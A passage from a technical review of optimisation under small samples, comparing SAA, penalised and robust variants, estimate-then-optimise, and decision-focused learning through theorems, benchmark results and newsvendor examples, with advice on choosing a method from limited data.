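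The results for DiDi are more encouraging. Fine-tuning the simulation model reduced regret by 24 per cent and hardly changed its forecast error. Most of the gain came with ε at or below 0.2, while forecast error kept rising at larger values. For the XGBoost forecasts, a neural network trained on SPO+ alone had nearly the same regret as fine-tuning (2.40 against 2.39) but a much higher mean squared error (2.04 against 0.49). The advantage of fine-tuning over SPO+ alone was therefore mostly in forecast accuracy, which matters to a company that also uses the forecasts for other purposes.

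Yang and colleagues describe their data as limited because DiDi can use only about three months of market history. Their data cover 105 cities over 102 days. If each city has a record for every day, that is more than 10,000 records, so the test does not show how the method performs with a few dozen.

### Penalised and robust versions of SAA

SAA has no forecasting model to regularise, but an analyst can still keep its decision from overfitting the sample. Regularised SAA minimises the average cost on the data plus λR(w), where R is a penalty on the decision w. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over a set of distributions, often all those within a given distance of the empirical distribution.

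The choice of distance determines what kind of caution results. Some distances allow only the weights on past observations to change. For a small set of this kind, DRO approximately minimises

average cost + k × standard deviation of cost,

where k depends on the size of the set. The Wasserstein distance also allows the observations themselves to move. In its simplest form, for costs convex in a quantity that can take any real value, DRO then adds the radius of the set times the steepest rate at which the cost can change with that quantity.

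The Wasserstein penalty leaves the newsvendor's order at the SAA order, because the steepest rate is 2 for every positive order and the penalty is therefore constant. The standard-deviation penalty varies with her order, and with few observations a slight change in caution can have a large effect. When past demands are 3, 8 and 16, the formula above keeps her order at 8 until k reaches 0.35, and then drops it to 3.

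### When SAA cannot be improved

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that, for large samples, such changes cannot improve on SAA as judged by second-order stochastic dominance. Under this criterion, a random regret A is at least as good as another, B, if E[u(A)] ≤ E[u(B)] for every nondecreasing convex function u. Anyone whose dislike of a loss grows at least in proportion to its size would then accept A in place of B.

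With a single decision, the proof is short. In a large sample, SAA's error is about Y/√n, where Y is normal with mean zero. A penalty of size λ shifts the decision by about λK, where K depends on the penalty. With H again the curvature of the expected cost at the optimum,

regret ≈ ½H(Y/√n + λK)² = ½HY²/n + ½Hλ²K² + HλKY/√n.

The first term is SAA's own regret, and the second is a loss from bias. The third averages zero for any given size of Y, because Y is as likely to be positive as negative, so it only adds variability. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both extra terms become negligible and the methods have essentially the same regret. If λ shrinks more slowly, the loss from bias dominates. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the penalised decision's regret is higher on average and more variable.

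The theorem assumes a smooth problem with a fixed number of decision variables, and a method that reduces to SAA when λ is zero. ETO with a correct model is not such a method, so its large-sample advantage over SAA does not contradict the theorem. Lam also applies the argument to ETO. Adding a penalty to ETO does not improve it in large samples, and minimising posterior expected cost gives the same large-sample regret.

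Ridge regression seems to be a counterexample, since a suitable penalty reduces expected squared error. Suppose the cost is (w − z)² and z is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The SAA decision is the sample mean, which has expected regret 1/n. Adding a penalty of λw² divides this decision by 1 + λ. The best λ is 1/n, which lowers expected regret to 1/(n + 1).

| Observations | SAA | Penalty with λ = 1/n | Penalty with λ = 1/√n |
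|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.191 |
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0476 | 0.0668 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0165 |

The best penalty always lowers expected regret, but only by 1/(n(n + 1)), or about 1/n². Like the gain from the best multiple of the sample mean, this is too small to affect the limit of n times the regret, which is what Lam's theorem concerns. Lam adds that the penalty changes the regret in individual samples by about 1/n^(3/2), which is more than the average gain. Those changes average out across samples, so expected regret still falls.

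### Gains with a finite sample

In *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim prove the earlier result that a little pessimism, as in DRO, or a little optimism can beat SAA on a finite sample. It holds for smooth problems, apart from exceptional cases, once the sample is moderately large. The best amount of pessimism or optimism is proportional to 1/n, and the gain is proportional to 1/n². This is consistent with Lam's theorem for the same reason as in the ridge example.

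Their inventory example shows why optimism can be the better choice. Each unit costs 9 and sells for 10. Demand is 250 plus an exponential amount with mean 10 on 90 per cent of days, and 250 minus an exponential amount with mean 60 on the rest. The best order is 250. With 30 observations, SAA orders an amount between the third- and fourth-lowest past demands. More than a third of samples contain at least four low-demand days, which puts that whole range below 250. But when SAA orders too much, the excess is usually small. A slightly larger order therefore helps on average.

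Gotoh, Kim and Lim report an average reward of 189 for SAA and 193 for the best optimistic decision across 5,000 simulated data sets. Any pessimism reduced the reward. But no order can earn more than about 191 on average under the demand distribution they state, so simulation error must affect these figures, and the true gain from optimism may differ from 4.

Near the SAA decision, optimism also increases the variance of the reward on the data, and Gotoh, Kim and Lim show that this makes the expected reward more sensitive to errors in the distribution. Pessimism reduces both the variance and the sensitivity, so a cautious decision-maker may prefer DRO even when its reward is slightly lower.

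### Weighting data against prior information

DRO can also draw on information from outside the sample, such as a mean and standard deviation from physical measurements or industry statistics. A decision based only on such information is stable when data are scarce but does not improve as they accumulate. Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing SAA and DRO*, propose minimising

(1 − λ) × average cost on the data + λ × worst expected cost consistent with the information,

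with λ = C/√n, so that the information counts for less as the sample grows.

Suppose the newsvendor knows that demand has a mean and standard deviation of 10 but does not know that it is exponential. Demand that is equally likely to be 0 or 20 has the same mean and standard deviation, and no order makes an expected profit in that case. Her worst-case profit is zero for every order up to 10 and negative above it, so the information discourages large orders and has no effect on small ones. With three observations and λ = ½, she still orders the sample median up to about 13.5, and goes above that only if all three past demands were higher. Her average regret falls from 1.40 under SAA to 0.85, because the information removes the variance caused by very large orders. ETO with the correct exponential model has an even lower average regret of 0.72, even though it isn't given the mean.

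The information generally causes bias in large samples, but not in this example, because the best order is below 10. In Lam's argument, a weight proportional to 1/√n is the borderline case, where the bias shrinks no faster than the sampling error. Under his conditions, SAA then has the lower regret in large samples. Jin and colleagues prove that the optimal value of their model converges to the true one, which is a weaker property. The case for their method therefore depends on its performance in smaller samples. In their tests on a portfolio problem, it outperformed Wasserstein DRO at every sample size, with the largest improvements when data were limited.

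### The cost of tuning

All these methods have at least one parameter that determines how much bias to accept, and its best value depends on the unknown distribution. In the ridge example, the general formula for the best penalty is λ = σ²/(nm²), where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The analyst does not know m, which is the quantity she is trying to estimate. If she knows σ and uses the sample mean in place of m, her expected regret with five observations is about 0.245, which is worse than the 0.200 of SAA with no penalty and the 0.167 of the best penalty. With 100 observations, the estimated penalty still does slightly worse than SAA, at 0.0103 against 0.0100.

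Gotoh, Kim and Lim had the same difficulty in their inventory example. They chose the amount of optimism or pessimism using the bootstrap, which creates artificial samples by drawing repeatedly from the observed data. With 30 observations, this method correctly selected optimism in 88 per cent of 500 data sets. With 15, it did so in 49 per cent, about the rate expected by chance, and the average choice was pessimistic by nearly nine times the best amount of optimism. Both the potential gain from a correction and the risk of choosing the wrong one are largest when data are scarcest.

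Decision-driven regularisation has two such parameters. Trying ten values of each gives 100 candidate models, and the one with the best validation score probably owes part of its lead to chance, as with the optimiser's curse. Fixing λ and μ in advance avoids this, but values that work on a simulated grid may not suit another task. Loke, Tang and colleagues show that the analyst can instead set a target for the blended cost and find the largest set of plausible models under which the decisions still meet it. A manager may find a cost target easier to choose than λ. The limit ε in fine-tuning is also easy to interpret, because it is the largest percentage by which a forecast may change.

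Tuning once for many problems also helps. Jin and colleagues give the example of a manager who orders stock for thousands of convenience stores with sales records of different lengths. The manager can estimate C once and use C/√n for each store, but would have to re-estimate the radius of a Wasserstein set whenever the sample changed. One of their suggestions is to set C to the square root of the smallest sample size the manager expects. This requires no tuning, but it gives no weight to data from a store with that sample size. If the smallest expected sample is three days, the method still gives the outside information a weight of 10 per cent for a store with 300 days of data.

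## What experiments show, and how to choose a method from little data

Theorems rank the methods most clearly when samples are large and the model is either right or clearly wrong. Experiments can cover the other cases, and researchers have run many of them on the same few test problems, most of which have linear costs. The usual score is the average SPO loss as a share of the cost of the best decision in hindsight. Papers often call this score regret, although the two differ when costs are noisy.

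### The shortest-path benchmark

Elmachtoub and Grigas set the pattern in 2017. A courier crosses a grid of 5 by 5 nodes with 40 roads, and five normally distributed features help to predict the costs. Each road has an index u, which is the sum of a random selection of the features divided by √5. The cost of the road is

[(u + 3)^deg + 1] × noise,

where the noise is either absent or uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. The competing models are mostly linear in the features, so they are well-specified when the degree, deg, is 1. Raising the degree bends the true relationship further away from a straight line. The next table shows by how much, for a road that depends on three of the five features. The last column compares the expected cost when the index is one standard deviation above its mean with the cost when it is one below.

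| Degree | Variation in expected cost that a straight line can explain | High cost relative to low cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 97% | 2.6 times |
| 4 | 80% | 8 times |
| 6 | 58% | 24 times |
| 8 | 39% | 68 times |

Elmachtoub and Grigas trained each method on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 records and repeated every setting 50 times, each time with a new true relationship. They compared SPO+, the convex substitute for decision cost, with least squares, random forests and a linear model fitted to absolute errors. The rankings below come from their description of the results, which they published as box plots.

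| Records | Degree 1 or 2, with noise | Degree 6 or 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Least squares slightly ahead of SPO+ | SPO+ best, random forest usually worst |
| 1,000 | Least squares slightly ahead of SPO+ | SPO+ best, random forest ahead of least squares |
| 5,000 | Least squares slightly ahead of SPO+ | SPO+ and random forest about equal |

These results agree with the theory. Elmachtoub and Grigas themselves suggest that SPO+ may overfit on small, noisy training sets.

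A hundred records is not a very small sample here, because each record contains the cost of all 40 roads and each road's line has only six coefficients. A more flexible model would need many more records. A full polynomial in five features has 21 coefficients at degree 2, 126 at degree 4 and 1,287 at degree 8, so with 100 records ordinary least squares could fit the right kind of model at degree 2 but not at degree 4.

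### Wider comparisons

In the *PyEPO* benchmark, Tang and Khalil used the same three sample sizes and added a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within given capacities) and a travelling-salesperson problem with 190 unknown costs. Two-stage linear regression again did well at low degrees and lost its advantage at high ones. SPO+ and a similar method, the perturbed Fenchel–Young loss, were the best or nearly the best throughout. But with 5,000 records, a two-stage random forest performed best in many cases.

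Tang and Khalil also tested a two-stage method that used ten minutes of automated model selection to minimise prediction error rather than decision cost. It usually led to better decisions than either linear regression or the default random forest, though it did not do well on the travelling-salesperson problem, which has 190 costs to predict. SPO+ still did better at high degrees. The software chose among five kinds of model, none of them linear, so it could not pick a linear model, which works best at low degrees.

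The survey *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities* (Mandi et al., 2023) uses seven problems to compare ten decision-focused methods with a model trained for accuracy. On the shortest-path problem with 1,000 records, the accuracy-trained model had the lowest regret at degree 1, tied with SPO+ at degree 2 and lost at higher degrees. On a portfolio problem, it came close to SPO+ and beat four decision-focused methods. On scheduling with real Irish electricity prices, SPO+ and several other methods beat it, but four decision-focused methods did not. The decision-focused methods' results therefore differed from one another as much as from those of the accuracy-trained model.

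The two benchmarks give conflicting results on one task, finding the minimum-weight path across terrain maps from the video game *Warcraft*, although both use part of the same standard image-recognition network. In the survey, training for accuracy gave much higher regret than decision-focused training, while Tang and Khalil found it about as good as SPO+. The training details evidently matter a great deal, so a large advantage in one implementation is weak evidence of a general advantage.

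Several studies from 2026 start from squared error and change it slightly to account for decisions, which narrows the gap between the two approaches. Wan and Liu tested their weighted squared error on a knapsack problem with 16 items. It clearly beat ordinary least squares and the decision-focused methods at degrees 1 and 2 with 100 to 400 records. On shortest paths, it beat the decision-focused methods at degree 1 and stayed competitive at high degrees. The differences were smaller in a portfolio problem, where a small forecast error changes the decision only slightly.

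Schutte and colleagues first fit an ordinary model, then refit it with more weight on the records where the same squared error harmed the decision more. They also stop penalising errors that only reinforce the right choice, such as a forecast that makes the best route look even faster than it is. Their method produced decisions about as good as those of leading decision-focused methods.

*Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) also reweights a linear model fitted by squared error, but with 400 partly corrupted records. Average regret fell from 0.57 to 0.49 at degree 2 and from 0.35 to 0.29 at degree 4. The PyEPO software rescales the costs when the degree changes, so the lower figures at degree 4 do not mean that the problem is easier.

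Experiments on real data are rarer. Müller, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven inventory management under customer substitution*, studied nine shops of a German bakery chain, where customers often buy a different product if their first choice has sold out. They trained a neural network to choose order quantities, with profit as the training objective, and compared it with a two-stage method that used the same data and kind of network. The profit-trained network did better on one of two product categories and was competitive on the other.

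The two-stage method adjusted its forecast for each day but assumed that forecast errors followed the same distribution every day. In simulations, the profit-trained network did better when the demand distribution depended on the features. A two-stage method that also modelled how the spread of these errors changes from day to day might therefore close some of the gap.

### Are the comparisons fair?

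In most of these benchmarks, the researchers chose how misspecified the model would be. This is useful for studying the effect of misspecification, but it does not show how often real problems resemble degree 1 or degree 8. A road whose expected cost varies 68-fold within an ordinary range of conditions would be unusual. Zhang (2025), in *Statistical Methodologies for Decision-Making and Uncertainty Reduction in Machine Learning*, suggests that misspecification may explain the good results that several papers report for IEO. By contrast, the design of the portfolio simulations by Wang and colleagues favours ETO, which fitted the same family of models that generated the data.

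Comparing two linear models isolates the effect of the training criterion. But an analyst who saw a curved relationship would probably try a curved model before changing the criterion. The fairest practical comparison is between the best two-stage method and the best integrated method that the same data and effort can produce. Yang and colleagues came closer to this by fine-tuning boosted trees on decision cost, and their gains on simulated data were very small.

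Tuning effort also differs between methods. The survey chose every method's settings by their regret on validation data. The accuracy-trained model and SPO+ each had eight possible settings, all learning rates, while another decision-focused method had 576. Tang and Khalil left their random forest at its default settings and tuned the decision-focused methods with a limited random search, which they say does not guarantee those methods' best performance.

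For most problems in the survey, the ten trials differed only in the model's random starting weights, so a narrow box plot shows that training was stable but not that the ranking would hold on a new sample. Elmachtoub and Grigas, and Tang and Khalil, drew new data for every trial, so their results include the variation between samples that matters when data are scarce.

An average can also hide rare, large losses. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) trained on 800 records and measured average regret in the worst tenth of test cases. They used the standard PyEPO data and a long-tailed version, in which some roads cost a tenth of the usual amount 80 per cent of the time and three times as much otherwise. In the knapsack version, some items are usually very valuable but occasionally almost worthless.

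| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+ with more weight on bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Shortest path, long tails | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack, standard data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Knapsack, long tails | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

Mandi and colleagues attribute the poor results of SPO+ on long tails to the equal weight it gives every record. Its known weakness with skewed costs is probably another reason. Suppose an ordinary road always costs 1 and an unreliable one has a usual cost of v, which is multiplied by 0.1 or 3 with the probabilities above. The unreliable road is cheaper on average only if v is below 1.47, but a model that minimises SPO+ chooses it whenever v is below 10. When v is between 1.47 and 10, SPO+ therefore does worse on average as well as in the tail.

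All of these benchmarks use at least 100 training records. Hu and colleagues, and Loke and colleagues, used as few as 50 in the simulations described earlier. For someone with a dozen records, the evidence consists mainly of small newsvendor and portfolio simulations and exact calculations.

### Cross-validation on decision cost

A decision-maker can use the cross-validation described earlier to compare whole methods on her own data instead of relying on a benchmark. She leaves out each group of records in turn, uses every method to compute a decision from the rest, and chooses the method whose decisions cost least on the omitted records.

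If the records are ordered in time, each test should use only earlier records for training, as Müller and colleagues did with a moving window of 110 weeks.

Cross-validation needs no model of the distribution and measures the cost of the decisions each method produces. Because it fits each method to less data than is available, it can favour the wrong one near the sample size where their ranking changes, but noise is usually a bigger problem.

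Suppose the newsvendor whose demand is uniform between 0 and 2 has 21 daily records. Expected regret is 0.051 for ETO with an exponential model and 0.022 for IEO, which orders the sample median. If she compares the methods by leave-one-out cross-validation, the difference between their average profits has a standard error of roughly 0.07, more than twice the true gap of 0.029. She would pick the worse method about a third of the time. This figure is rough because the training sets share most of their records, which makes their errors correlated.

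### How many held-out demands it takes

The difficulty remains even in the simpler task of comparing two fixed order quantities on demands that weren't used to choose them. The best design is a paired comparison, which evaluates both orders on the same days. If the orders are a and b, with a smaller than b, the larger order earns b − a less on any day when demand is below a, and b − a more on any day when demand is above b. On most days, the difference is therefore either a loss or an equal gain, and its average depends on which happens slightly more often.

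Let D be the difference in profit on one day. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test at the 5 per cent level, she needs about

7.85 × (variance of D) / (mean of D)²

held-out demands. The table applies this to exponential demand with a mean of 10, where the best order is 6.93 and earns 3.07.

| Orders compared | Difference in expected profit | Held-out demands needed |
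|---|---|---|
| 6.93 and 15 | 2.53 | 57 |
| 6.93 and 10 | 0.43 | 360 |
| 6.93 and 8 | 0.055 | 2,800 |
| 6.24 and 8 | 0.031 | 25,000 |

An order of 15 loses more than four-fifths of the profit, yet she would still need about two months of daily records to detect this reliably. The last row compares the orders that ETO and IEO derive from demands of 3, 8 and 16, and it would take her 67 years to tell the two orders apart.

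Without pairing, she would test orders of 6.93 and 10 on different days and need about 3,200 days for each, instead of 360 in total.

Near the best order, halving the distance between two orders roughly quadruples the number of held-out demands needed to show which is better. Suppose demand is exponential and ETO's order misses the best one by one standard deviation of its sampling error, a typical amount. Showing that ETO's order is worse then takes about 65 times as many held-out demands as ETO used to compute it. A newsvendor who splits 20 records in half would need about 650 held-out demands but has only 10.

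She only has to choose an order, not prove a difference at the 5 per cent level, so she can pick whichever earned more. Choosing this way between orders of 6.93 and 10, she would be wrong about 32 per cent of the time with ten held-out demands and 5 per cent of the time with 125. Since mistakes between nearly equal orders cost little, cross-validation is reasonable for ruling out very bad methods, but with little data it is a poor guide to small differences.

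### Choosing among many methods

The optimiser's curse applies to choosing among methods as it does to choosing among projects, and it gets worse as more methods are compared. If all the settings are equally good and their validation errors are independent, the best of eight looks better than it is by about 1.4 standard errors on average, and the best of 576 by about 3.1. Real settings have correlated errors, which makes the effect smaller. The large benchmarks avoid this bias by reporting regret on separate test data, but someone with 20 records can hardly spare any for a final test.

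She can limit the damage by comparing only two or three methods and choosing a default in advance. She would then switch only if another method beats the default by more than the standard error of the difference. This rule misses some small real gains, but it makes her less likely to switch because of noise.

As with tuning, having many similar problems makes the choice much easier. If a chain has 1,000 products with 21 records each and uses one method for all of them, the standard error in the uniform example falls from about 0.07 to 0.002, far below the gap of 0.029. This assumes that errors are independent across products. Demand for different breads in one town depends on the same weather and holidays, so the real improvement would be smaller.

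### Checking the model and using outside knowledge

A standard test of fit can be a poor guide to choosing between ETO and IEO, because it assesses the whole distribution and not every error in the distribution affects the order. If demand is uniform and the newsvendor assumes it is normal, a test with several hundred records will almost certainly reject the model. At her usual prices, though, ETO with this wrong model has only about a third of the regret of IEO, so switching to IEO because of the test would make her orders worse.

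A test can also miss an error that matters. If festivals bring exceptional demand on 5 per cent of days, a sample of 20 days has a 36 per cent chance of containing no festival, in which case no test on that sample can detect their effect.

A more relevant check is to count how often demand fell below the model's recommended order. At her prices, this should happen on half of all days. In the example that fits an exponential model to uniform demand, ETO's order settles, as data accumulate, at a level that demand falls below on only 35 per cent of days. For a fixed order, this check needs about 80 records to detect the error reliably, whereas comparing profits with those of the best order needs about 290. But even 80 is far more than the six or so records at which IEO overtakes ETO, so passing the check with 20 records gives little reassurance.

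Knowledge from outside the data can supply what a small sample lacks. If the newsvendor knows the festival dates, she can plan those days separately and use the exponential model for the rest. It also helps to know how the data were recorded. In the bakery data, products had sold out in 24 per cent of sales hours for buns and 28 per cent for breads, so recorded sales often understate demand, and cross-validation on uncorrected sales would favour orders that are too low.

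Müller and colleagues therefore reconstructed demand from the hourly pattern on days when the product did not sell out. This is sensible, but the estimates could be wrong if customers arrive at different hours on the busiest days, when products are most likely to run out. A small sample also provides too little evidence to correct mistaken outside knowledge.

An analyst can use simulation to see how the methods behave at her exact sample size. She fits a model to her records, draws thousands of samples of the same size from it, applies each method to every sample and calculates its average regret. This avoids large-sample approximations and takes very little computation.

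The simulation can mislead her because it assumes that the fitted model is true. With an exponential model and 21 records, it will always show ETO with about half the regret of IEO, whatever her records contain, because the ratio does not depend on mean demand. If demand is actually uniform, ETO has more than twice the regret of IEO.

She learns more by simulating from several distributions she considers plausible. The table gives the average share of the best possible profit that each method loses. ETO assumes exponential demand throughout, and IEO orders the sample median.

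| Records | Exponential demand: ETO | Exponential demand: IEO | Uniform demand: ETO | Uniform demand: IEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 29% | 13% | 14% |
| 21 | 4% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| 101 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 10% | 1.0% |

With five records, ETO does better in both cases, so the newsvendor does not need to know which distribution is right. With 21, each method does better in one case, but the largest loss is 8 per cent for IEO and 10 per cent for ETO. With 101, IEO's loss is less than one percentage point higher than ETO's if demand is exponential, and nearly nine points lower if it is uniform. A cautious newsvendor would therefore switch from ETO to the median at around 20 records, even without knowing the shape of demand.

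Her answer depends on which distributions she includes. If she replaced the uniform distribution with exponential demand plus festivals on 5 per cent of days, ETO would keep its lead until about 60 records.
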